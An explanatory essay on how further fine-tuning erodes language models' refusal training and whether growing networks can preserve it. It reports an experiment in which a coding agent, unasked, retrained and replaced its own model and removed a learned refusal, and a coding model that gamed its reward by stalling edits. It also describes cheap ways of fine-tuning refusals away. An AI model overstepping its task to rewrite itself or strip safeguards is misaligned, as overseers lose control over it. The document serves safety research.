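# Can networks that grow protect safety fine-tuning when deployed models keep learning?

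## What does it mean for a deployed model to keep learning, and what needs protecting?

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sets, by changing its weights or adding new ones. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to refuse harmful requests, but later training on other material often weakens the refusals, even when the material is harmless. This is an example of a general problem, new learning overwriting old, that researchers have known about since the 1980s. One of their remedies was a network that grows, keeping its old weights fixed and learning each new task in added ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado observe in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) that researchers have studied how well the classical remedies preserve a model's safety less than how well they preserve its skills.

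A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on some examples, computes a loss $L(\theta)$ that is large when the output is far from the desired one, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

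$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. The loss is computed only on the current examples, so the rule does not account for how well the weights worked on earlier ones. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) notes that many settings of $\theta$ perform equally well on any one task, so a setting that suits the new task probably lies close to one that suits the old. But plain gradient steps on the new task have no particular tendency to find that nearby setting.

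Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Part of that training is safety fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow other safety rules. Developers show it examples of good refusals or reward the responses that human or automated raters prefer. All these stages adjust the same weights. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) puts it, "There's no firewall protecting 'safety weights' from 'capability weights.'" Some researchers trace refusal to a small part of the network, but ordinary fine-tuning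 can change that part too.

### What refusal looks like, and how to measure it

The simplest refusal is a sentence such as "I can't help with that," but newer models often respond less bluntly. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a training approach, introduced with GPT-5, that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits. Its example is a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The same request could come from someone preparing a holiday display or someone building a bomb.

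The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Lower is safer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's procedure is typical. They took the 320 plainly worded harmful requests in the test portion of HarmBench, a public collection, and dropped those about copyright, which left 240. They gave each request to the model under test and passed the response to a judge model, a second language model fine-tuned to label HarmBench responses as harmful or safe. Then

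$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of responses labelled harmful}}{\text{number of harmful requests}}$$

With 240 requests, one changed response moves the ASR by about 0.4 percentage points. The judge checks for harmful content, so a garbled or evasive reply also counts as safe. The ASR also depends on the requests and the judge, so one paper's ASR is a poor guide to another's.

A model that refused everything would score a perfect zero, so careful studies also report the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. They test this with harmless requests that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 500 requests from the OR-Bench-hard set and 250 from the XSTest set, and had a different judge model, WildGuard, label each response as refusal or compliance.

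Their results show how misleading ASR can be by itself. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model with public weights, on three ordinary tasks in a row. When they mixed in stored examples of correct refusals and of harmless requests answered properly, ASR ended on average 51.1 points below the original model's, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard ended 53.4 points above the original's. A second method used the same stored examples only to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original's. It lowered ASR by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. The first method looks much better on ASR alone, but most users would find the second model far more usable.

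The gentler method pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, so "keeping" safety also means keeping the original's faults. The original may already have answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones.

### Forgetting and its remedies

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier learning caused by training on something new. Kirkpatrick and colleagues demonstrated it with images of handwritten digits. For each task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random way, so all tasks were equally hard but each needed a different solution. When they trained a network on the second task with plain gradient descent, its performance on the first fell quickly, and it kept falling as they continued training and added more tasks.

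The obvious fix is to hold the weights near their old values. When the researchers penalised movement in every weight equally, the network lost much less of the first task but could not learn the second properly, because the penalty left too little free capacity. This is the basic tension in continual learning, and every method has to settle it somehow. Their own method, elastic weight consolidation, makes the penalty unequal:

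$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i s_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters overall. The stiffness $s_i$ estimates how sensitive the old task is to weight $i$, so the penalty holds important weights closer to their old values. With this penalty, the network learned the new digit tasks and retained the old ones, and its error grew only modestly. The same team also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games. An agent learned to play several games with the penalty but never more than one under plain gradient descent.

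Regularisation methods, such as elastic weight consolidation, penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier learning. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier training, in this case refusals, into later training. Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would disturb what earlier learning relies on. Merging trains a copy of the model on the new material, then combines the copy's weights with the original's, for instance by averaging them. Parameter isolation with growth freezes the weights that serve earlier learning and trains added weights for the new task. Progressive networks are its strictest form because they freeze everything learned so far. Dynamically expandable networks are less strict and retrain some old units, adding new ones when needed.

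For a safety-tuned language model, the first task in the sequence is refusal, and the later tasks are whatever its owner wants it to learn. Safety erosion is the weakening of refusal and other safety behaviour by later training on something else.

### Notes are not weights

Many products that seem to learn do not change the model's weights. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or consults an uploaded file, the software adds stored text to the model's input along with the question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a document store, but no one knows a reliable way to remove the same material once it is in the weights.

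Text memory is risky too, because a note can change how a model behaves in every later session, and several agents may share one file of notes. But an overseer can read, filter or wipe the notes. A 2026 forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, treats the difference between notes and weight updates as one of degree. It identifies the dangerous updates as those that are both illegible and unbounded, where unbounded means that the model can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Weight updates tend to be harder to read than notes. The post also points out that safety measures have so far had a "last-mover advantage", since developers apply them before release and nothing retrains the model afterwards. Learning in deployment removes that advantage. Growing networks are a remedy for forgetting in the weights, so the cases that follow all involve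 weight changes.

### How deployed models' weights change

Developers still train, freeze, evaluate and then deploy most large commercial models, and conversations with users don't change the weights until the next version. As of late 2026, weights change after release in several other ways, some routine and some used only in research.

**Customer fine-tuning** is an established commercial practice. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service in which a customer uploads at least ten sample prompts with the desired answers, and OpenAI uses them to update a model's weights. OpenAI then tests the result in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many responses fail in any of them. The company is closing this service. Under its published timetable, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs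 from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

The practice continues on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that began with 14 such models and has since added more than 20, the largest with a trillion parameters. Its business customers have trained models for financial judgement, hardware design and specialised coding. The customer supplies the data, the loss and the training loop, and so decides whether the data contains any refusals.

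In **successive domain adaptation**, a company tunes a model for one job and later tunes the result for another. Commercial tools support this. OpenAI's service accepts an already fine-tuned model as a starting point, and Thinking Machines Lab publishes a training recipe intended for continual learning. It is harder to establish how often companies chain several rounds, and the evidence on how this affects refusal comes from research. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tuned two open-weight models on code generation, German summarisation and science questions in all six orders. Without a protective measure, both models ended with a higher attack success rate (ASR) than they started with, and much of the variation depended on which task came last.

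The researchers used LoRA adapters, a common method that takes little compute. A LoRA adapter is a small pair of trainable matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. The old weights stay fixed during each round of training, but the model's answers come from the sum. The researchers also merged each finished adapter into the weights before training the next.

**Periodic retraining on usage data** is in production, at least at Cursor, which makes a code editor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company updates its coding model, Composer. It gathers billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. One cycle takes about five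 hours. Cursor had earlier used a similar loop for Tab, which suggests code as the user types, and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step.

This kind of training can change behaviour in ways no one intended. Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical case in which a model trained to satisfy users gradually refuses less, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose. The Composer case concerned editing rather than refusals, but in both, the reward omits something the developer cares about.

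Cursor still releases fixed versions and tests each one first. A model whose weights change during its conversations, without a fixed version to test before release, would go a step further. In January 2026 the Oxford initiative judged that frontier models were not yet learning continually at scale.

**Agents that retrain the model they run on** are still a research subject. *SIA-W*, presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is a framework in which an agent improves its own tools and prompts and then updates its model's weights using feedback from the task. On a legal classification test, doing both scored 16 percentage points higher than improving only the tools and prompts. In a November paper, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a language model repair a deliberately broken version of itself by changing its weights. Downes (2026)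 comments on that paper under the same title.

The researchers in those projects meant the model to change, but in September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported that an agent had retrained a model without being asked. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent was given a routine maintenance task and traced the fault to the open-weight model that powered both the application and the agent itself. The agent then fine-tuned and replaced that model, although its instructions mentioned neither training nor deployment. Irregular also showed that such self-modification could remove a learned refusal, and that the change reached every service that shared the model. The agent had access to the weights, training tools and means of deployment, which many real systems would withhold, and agents completed the whole update less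 reliably than they proposed it. The experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is outside the laboratory.

### The question

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several possible responses, including a requirement to separate "stable" components, which carry the safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones, which learn in deployment. It adds that none of its proposals is fully developed. Progressive networks appear to provide this separation already, since they store old learning in weights that later training cannot change.

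A safety-tuned model $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. Growth adds new weights $\varphi$ and trains only those, producing a larger system $g_{\theta,\varphi}$. The old weights don't change, so anyone who keeps the original architecture can still run $f_\theta$ and get the same refusals. But users receive the output of $g_{\theta,\varphi}$. The question is whether $g_{\theta,\varphi}$, after training on new material, refuses harmful requests at least as reliably as $f_\theta$ did, including those in the domain it has just learned, without refusing more harmless ones.

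## How much refusal is lost when training continues, and why?

Research on safety erosion in language models builds largely on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023), which measured how fine-tuning affects refusal. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had recently begun to let customers do, and trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share that scored 5, called the harmfulness rate, is a strict form of ASR.

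| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

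The ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 to train on at OpenAI and took five gradient steps on Llama. In the "obedient agent" examples, the model adopts a new, absolutely obedient identity and carries out harmless requests. These examples contain nothing toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. The last two rows are the most relevant to a model that keeps learning in ordinary use, because Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The researchers trained on each for only one pass, with the recommended settings for Llama. Larger steps and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more. After training, the models complied more often with harmful requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others.

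Later studies found the same effect in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of two models on just 100 Alpaca examples. ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also gave another copy of Llama 256 extra refusal examples first, which lowered its ASR to 0%, but the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 85.7%. The training was harsh, with five passes through the data and large steps, and Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. A developer who trained more carefully would probably lose less refusal.

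Still, developers have a reason to use a higher learning rate (the step size $\eta$), which generally produced better accuracy on the new task in the *DataRx* (2026) experiments. Mistral, which started with the weakest refusals, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate. *DataRx* suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated this loss because they used well-aligned models and low learning rates.

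The loss also depends on the training material, in ways that are hard to predict. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it on school mathematics problems raised the rate only to 3.3%, and a Gemma model hardly changed on either task. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses from the same mathematics problems in two other models, even though the training changed only LoRA adapters. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how much refusal a model loses in a round of ordinary training.

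### Safety comes first, and suffers for it

Developers normally teach a model to refuse before customers train it further. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that order matters. The researchers paired three question-answering tasks with three safety tasks and trained Llama-2-7B on each pair in both orders, using 2,261 examples per task. In all nine pairs, the safety task lost more from being trained first than the question-answering task did. The average loss was 17.9 percentage points for safety and 3.8 for question answering. The largest loss was on a test of social bias, where accuracy fell 46.9 points after training on commonsense questions.

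None of the three safety tasks measured refusal. One required the model to label statements as toxic or harmless, another to answer questions without relying on stereotypes, and the third to respond gracefully after saying something unsafe. The researchers chose the version of Llama without chat training because refusals would have complicated the measurements. The result therefore concerns safety-related skills in general. The losses also differed between groups. When training continued after the toxicity task, the model's accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims.

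Ung and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the loss. If the weights have settled at a low point of the safety loss, a later change $\Delta\theta$ raises that loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

where $H$ describes how the loss curves in every direction and $\rho$ is its sharpest curvature. In a narrow valley, a small sideways step costs a lot. Two of the three safety tasks ended in markedly narrower valleys than the question-answering tasks, and tasks in narrow valleys suffered more forgetting. With only six tasks, that correlation is suggestive. It also leaves open why safety training should end in such a narrow place.

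Researchers have proposed several explanations for why refusal is lost. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) groups them into those about the model, such as the ones below, and those about the data, such as how closely the new examples resemble those used in safety training.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a harmful answer $h = h_1 h_2 h_3 \ldots$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

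$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2 h_3 \ldots \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The model then almost never starts a harmful answer, but would readily continue one. The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues calls this shallow safety alignment. In its experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model's ASR reached 42.1%. The probabilities that the two models assigned to each token of a harmful answer also differed mostly at the start.

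If refusal depends on so few tokens, a little training can undo it. In training on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens of the answers produced the largest gradients, and ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. To test whether those tokens were responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a modified loss that strongly limited change in the first five tokens and only weakly limited it in the rest. ASR after training on the harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. After training on conversation summaries, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model summarised almost as well. On the mathematics problems, the restriction lowered accuracy by about four points.

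This is good evidence because it changes the suspected cause and observes the effect. However, it comes from models that open refusals with stock phrases. Newer models that try to give a safe partial answer may depend less on their first words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but it also presents a model trained differently. That model first assesses the request, and its safety-related changes are spread across this longer passage.

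A model's internal state can still distinguish harmful from harmless material as it writes, even where safety training has little effect on the next word. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a test in which researchers interrupted a response by inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at those markers separated the two kinds of material very clearly, and more clearly the further the response had gone.

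### A pull back towards pretraining

A second explanation starts from the amounts of data. Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety fine-tuning, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a disturbed model tends to return to what it learned from the larger set. They call this elasticity. Their theory treats a model as a device for compressing data, since good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. Let $\gamma$ measure how badly the model compresses a data set, and let $l$ be the amount of new training data relative to the safety data. Then, under their assumptions,

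$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{safety}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pretraining}}}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of safety data}}$$

$\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is a million times larger, the fit to the safety data worsens on the order of a million times faster. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

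In one experiment, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), deeper safety training moves the model further from its stable pretrained state, so the force pulling it back is stronger.

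Those experiments used unsafe examples, which push directly against refusal, so they are weak evidence about ordinary data. The theorem also describes a model trained on all three data sets together, whereas real training happens in sequence. Guo and colleagues' results offer a rough check on harmless data. They trained one copy of each model on 256 refusal examples and another on about 10,000, and both copies had an ASR of 0%. After 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR rose to 85.7% in the Llama copy with less safety training and 59.6% in the copy with more. For Qwen, the figures were 72.4% and 67.5%. The extra safety training helped a little in both models, which is the opposite of what we would expect from rebound. Elasticity may describe harmful fine-tuning fairly well but explain little of the damage from harmless data.

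### Conflicting updates, and updates that bend

Gradient interference is the standard explanation of ordinary forgetting. One small step on the new task changes the safety loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the safety loss goes up. The dot product is zero when they are at right angles, so to this approximation the step leaves the safety loss unchanged. Training only on examples that don't conflict with refusal should therefore protect it.

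Guo and colleagues tried to avoid this conflict by training Llama-3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. This reduced the damage, but ASR still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second ranking method helped less, and for the copy with the most safety training it produced a higher ASR than random selection did.

One possible reason is that a ranking made before training can only measure conflict at the starting point. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this, starting with the puzzle of why harmless training weakens refusal at all. Refusal seems to depend on few directions among the model's billions of weights. An earlier pruning study found that removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed it. A random update to $n$ weights puts only about $d/n$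 of its squared length into any given set of $d$ directions, so when $n$ is in the billions, harmless training should almost always miss the directions that refusal depends on.

Their answer is that the update may miss at first and then bend. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task at the start and $t$ the length of training. For small $t$, the weights move by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

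The first term is the initial direction, which by assumption is nearly at right angles to everything refusal depends on. The second term appears because the gradient itself changes as the weights move, and nothing keeps that change at right angles too. Suppose it has a component of strength $\gamma$ in the sensitive directions. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the compression measure above.) The drift into those directions then grows with $t^2$. Damage grows with the square of the drift, as in Ung and colleagues' formula, so

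$$\text{damage} \propto \gamma^2 t^4$$

Under this law, doubling the length of training multiplies the damage by 16, so refusal would look stable at first and then fail quickly. A defence that identifies the sensitive directions once, before training, and removes them from the first updates would not be enough.

Springer and colleagues' theorem is conditional, though they describe the damage as inevitable. It covers only early training, and it assumes that the model starts with exactly the refusals its developer wanted and that $\gamma$ is not negligible. Calculating the necessary curvature in a real model took too much computation, so their experiments, on two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, tested other parts of the account. As predicted, sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. After full fine-tuning on seven data sets, weight change in those directions mostly distinguished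 the damaging data from the mild, with one clear exception, but this did not hold for LoRA adapters. The measure also uses the final weight change, so it cannot show whether the training path bent along the way. The theory plausibly explains why low initial conflict offers little protection, but the fourth-power law still needs a direct test.

### Is the old behaviour erased?

These accounts describe how refusal weakens, but they don't settle whether the model has lost what it learned or has merely stopped using it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that much apparent forgetting is the latter. They repeated the "obedient agent" training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its safety score on a public set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained the model on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the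 original model, and the score returned to about 99%.

Ten examples can hardly contain everything that the original safety training did. But the model might also have learned a crude new habit of refusing, so the team ran a cleaner test with invented facts. They trained a new language model on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they taught it about 20,000 more people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained the model on questions about half of the first group and tested it on the other half. Accuracy there returned to nearly 100%, and even at the end of the new training it recovered to 96%. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the facts must have survived in the weights. What the model had lost was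 the ability to bring them out in answer to a question. (The team's remedy was to freeze the lower layers.)

Guo and colleagues looked for something similar inside a safety-trained Llama. They used the refusal margin, the model's score for starting a refusal minus its score for starting to comply:

$$m(x) = \max_{t \in R} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in C} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ as the first token of the response, $R$ is a list of tokens that open refusals, and $C$ is a list of tokens that open compliant answers. A positive margin favours refusal. The researchers applied the model's final scoring step to its intermediate layers to follow both scores through the network. After 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers in response to a harmful request. The compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the average margin never became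 positive.

Their repair experiments are consistent with this. Ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Without any retraining, starting the response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut one model's ASR from 59.6% to 2.1%, though another's fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%. The prefix result is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a model with no safety training tends to continue a refusal that has already begun. Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the margin, but that is nearly guaranteed, since almost nothing happens between the final layer and the choice of token. Copying earlier layers recovered less, which is more informative because it places most of the change late in the network.

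*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) also found that ordinary training of models that take spoken input suppressed refusal but left their detection of harm in place. Training on harmful material may also change how models represent harm. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), such training reduced the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. It also rotated the internal directions that represent harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. The case that further training disconnects refusal rather than erasing it is therefore strongest when the new material is harmless and the training is short.

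A shrinking margin may also stay hidden for some time. A model refuses as long as the margin is above zero, so a test that counts refusals may show no change while the margin falls from 10 to 1. In an exploratory experiment from August 2026, an independent researcher taught a tiny language model to refuse certain inputs and then trained it on an unrelated task. In three nearly identical runs, refusal collapsed after 210, 2,000 and 300 steps, but the margin fell smoothly from the start in all three, halving roughly every 40 to 150 steps. Three runs of a toy model with an artificial refusal rule cannot establish how a commercial model behaves, and the researcher noticed the pattern only afterwards.

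### New bad behaviour is a different problem

Emergent misalignment differs from safety erosion, in which a model stops doing something it used to do. Training on a narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code, can lead a model to behave badly in unrelated areas, in ways it never did before.

Erosion and emergent misalignment can occur together, and researchers do not always separate them. Springer and colleagues offer their geometric theory as an explanation of emergent misalignment, and their training data included bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Both made the models about as harmful as openly harmful data did. But they tested for erosion, by measuring how far the models complied with 520 harmful requests. Detecting emergent misalignment requires asking harmless questions and checking whether the replies are harmful. The difference matters for any method that works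 by preserving old behaviour, because a model could keep every refusal it learned and still pick up harmful behaviour from new data.

### Overwritten or outvoted

For a harmful request $x$, the refusal margin after further training is the old margin plus whatever the training contributed:

$$m_{\text{after}}(x) = m_{\text{before}}(x) + \Delta(x)$$

The model stops refusing when $\Delta(x)$ is negative and larger in magnitude than the old margin. In ordinary fine-tuning, $\Delta(x)$ comes from overwriting the old weights, so the original model is lost unless a copy was saved. But $\Delta(x)$ can also come from new weights added alongside unchanged old ones. The old computation then still favours refusal as strongly as before, but the new weights' contribution outweighs it. A system might also bypass the old computation by sending the request to a new component that never learned to refuse.

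Guo and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 with LoRA adapters, which add new weights and leave the original ones frozen. The adapters could still override the model's refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) was 2.4% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, slightly lower than at the start, but 44.8% after 5,000.

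## How do progressive and expandable networks prevent forgetting?

A LoRA adapter's output is added to that of the frozen weights, which changes the input to every later layer. A progressive network avoids this by keeping the old network intact, with its own output, and growing a second network beside it. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz et al., 2016), from Google DeepMind, introduced the design for agents that learn one video game after another.

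*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a basic tension in continual learning between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (taking in new knowledge). Progressive networks freeze their old weights for complete stability and add new ones for plasticity, so they keep growing. Later designs use less space, but some do so by weakening the protection against forgetting.

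### One column per task

Training starts with an ordinary network, column 1, which learns the first task. The training program then freezes column 1, so its weights no longer change, and trains column 2 on the second task, starting from random weights. Column 2 receives the same kind of input as column 1, and each of its layers also receives column 1's features through lateral connections. For a third task, the program freezes column 2 as well and adds column 3, which receives features from both older columns.

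Layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

Here $h_{k,i}$ is the list of numbers, called features, that the layer outputs, and $h_{k,0}$ is the network's input. $W_{k,i}$ holds the column's own weights, which connect the layer to the one below it. $U_{k,j,i}$ holds the lateral weights, which bring in features from the layer below in an older column $j$. The function $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero in all intermediate layers. In column 1 the sum is empty, so the formula describes an ordinary network. In a game-playing agent, a column's last layer gives the probability of each possible action.

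In practice Rusu and colleagues used a slightly more elaborate lateral connection, which they called an adapter:

$$h_{k,i} = f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + U_{k,i}\,f\big(V_{k,i}\,\alpha\,H_{k,i-1}\big)\Big)$$

The list $H_{k,i-1}$ joins the features of all the older columns end to end. The trainable number $\alpha$ adjusts their scale, $V_{k,i}$ compresses them into a shorter list, and $U_{k,i}$ passes the result to the new layer. Unlike a LoRA adapter, this adapter sits between columns and does not alter the output of any frozen layer.

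The new column does not have to use what it reads. Training can set the lateral weights near zero, so that the column learns its task almost alone. Rusu and colleagues wanted this freedom because successive tasks might be unrelated or even conflict outright.

### Why an old column cannot forget

The guarantee rests on two facts: the old weights are constants, and no connection runs from a new column to an old one. Column 1's first layer depends only on the input and on frozen weights, so it puts out the same features as before. Its second layer depends only on those features and on more frozen weights, so it doesn't change either, and so on up to the output. Column 2, once frozen, reads only itself and column 1, so the argument covers it too. If $F^{(j)}(x)$ is the output of column $j$ for input $x$, then

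$$F^{(j)}_{\text{after}}(x) = F^{(j)}_{\text{before}}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

This equation rules out damage to old learning, whereas elastic weight consolidation only makes it less likely. The guarantee holds even for untested inputs, whatever the new data contain, however large the training steps are and however long training lasts. An update can't start out harmless and then shift towards sensitive weights, because those weights receive no update.

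The guarantee holds only if everything that shapes the old output stays fixed, including numbers that change without gradient descent. For example, many image networks rescale their features with running averages of recent data. If those averages kept updating on the new task, the old column's output would drift even with frozen weights. Any processing before the columns must also stay fixed. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) point out in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* that once a module is frozen, the kind of input it receives must not change.

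Someone also has to choose the correct column for each input. The equation describes each column separately, so a progressive network with three columns has three outputs.

A saved copy of the old model satisfies the same equation. Rusu and colleagues acknowledge that one could copy each model before fine-tuning it, and object only that it would be unclear which copy to start from when a new task arrives. A progressive network's advantage over saved copies is therefore transfer, the use of old features to learn new tasks faster or better.

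Freezing also stops the old columns from improving, so any mistakes in column 1 are permanent. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) counts this lack of improvement as a drawback, because learning a related task might otherwise have made the agent better at an earlier one.

Progressive networks also make new learning easy to undo, although *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) observes that most parameter-isolation methods were not designed with rollback as an explicit goal. Deleting the newest column restores the earlier system exactly, but deleting a middle column would break the later columns that take input from it.

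### What the first experiments measured

Because the design made forgetting impossible, Rusu and colleagues tested transfer. They used three groups of tasks. The first was the Atari game Pong and versions of it with a noisy, flipped, recoloured or zoomed picture. In the second, agents learned up to three Atari games (Seaquest, River Raid and Pong) and then one of 12 others, such as Boxing or Gopher. The third was a set of 3D mazes in which the agent collects good items and avoids bad ones.

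The transfer score is an agent's average score over all of training, expressed as a percentage of the average score of a single new network trained only on the target task. It therefore reflects both learning speed and final skill. The researchers ran each experiment 25 times with different random settings and averaged the best three runs.

| Design | Pong variants, mean / median | Atari, mean / median | Mazes, mean / median |
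|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, only output layer retrained | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Pretrained, all layers fine-tuned | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| Two columns, older one random and frozen | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Progressive, two columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
| Progressive, three columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | not tested |
| Progressive, four columns | not tested | 141 / 116 | not tested |

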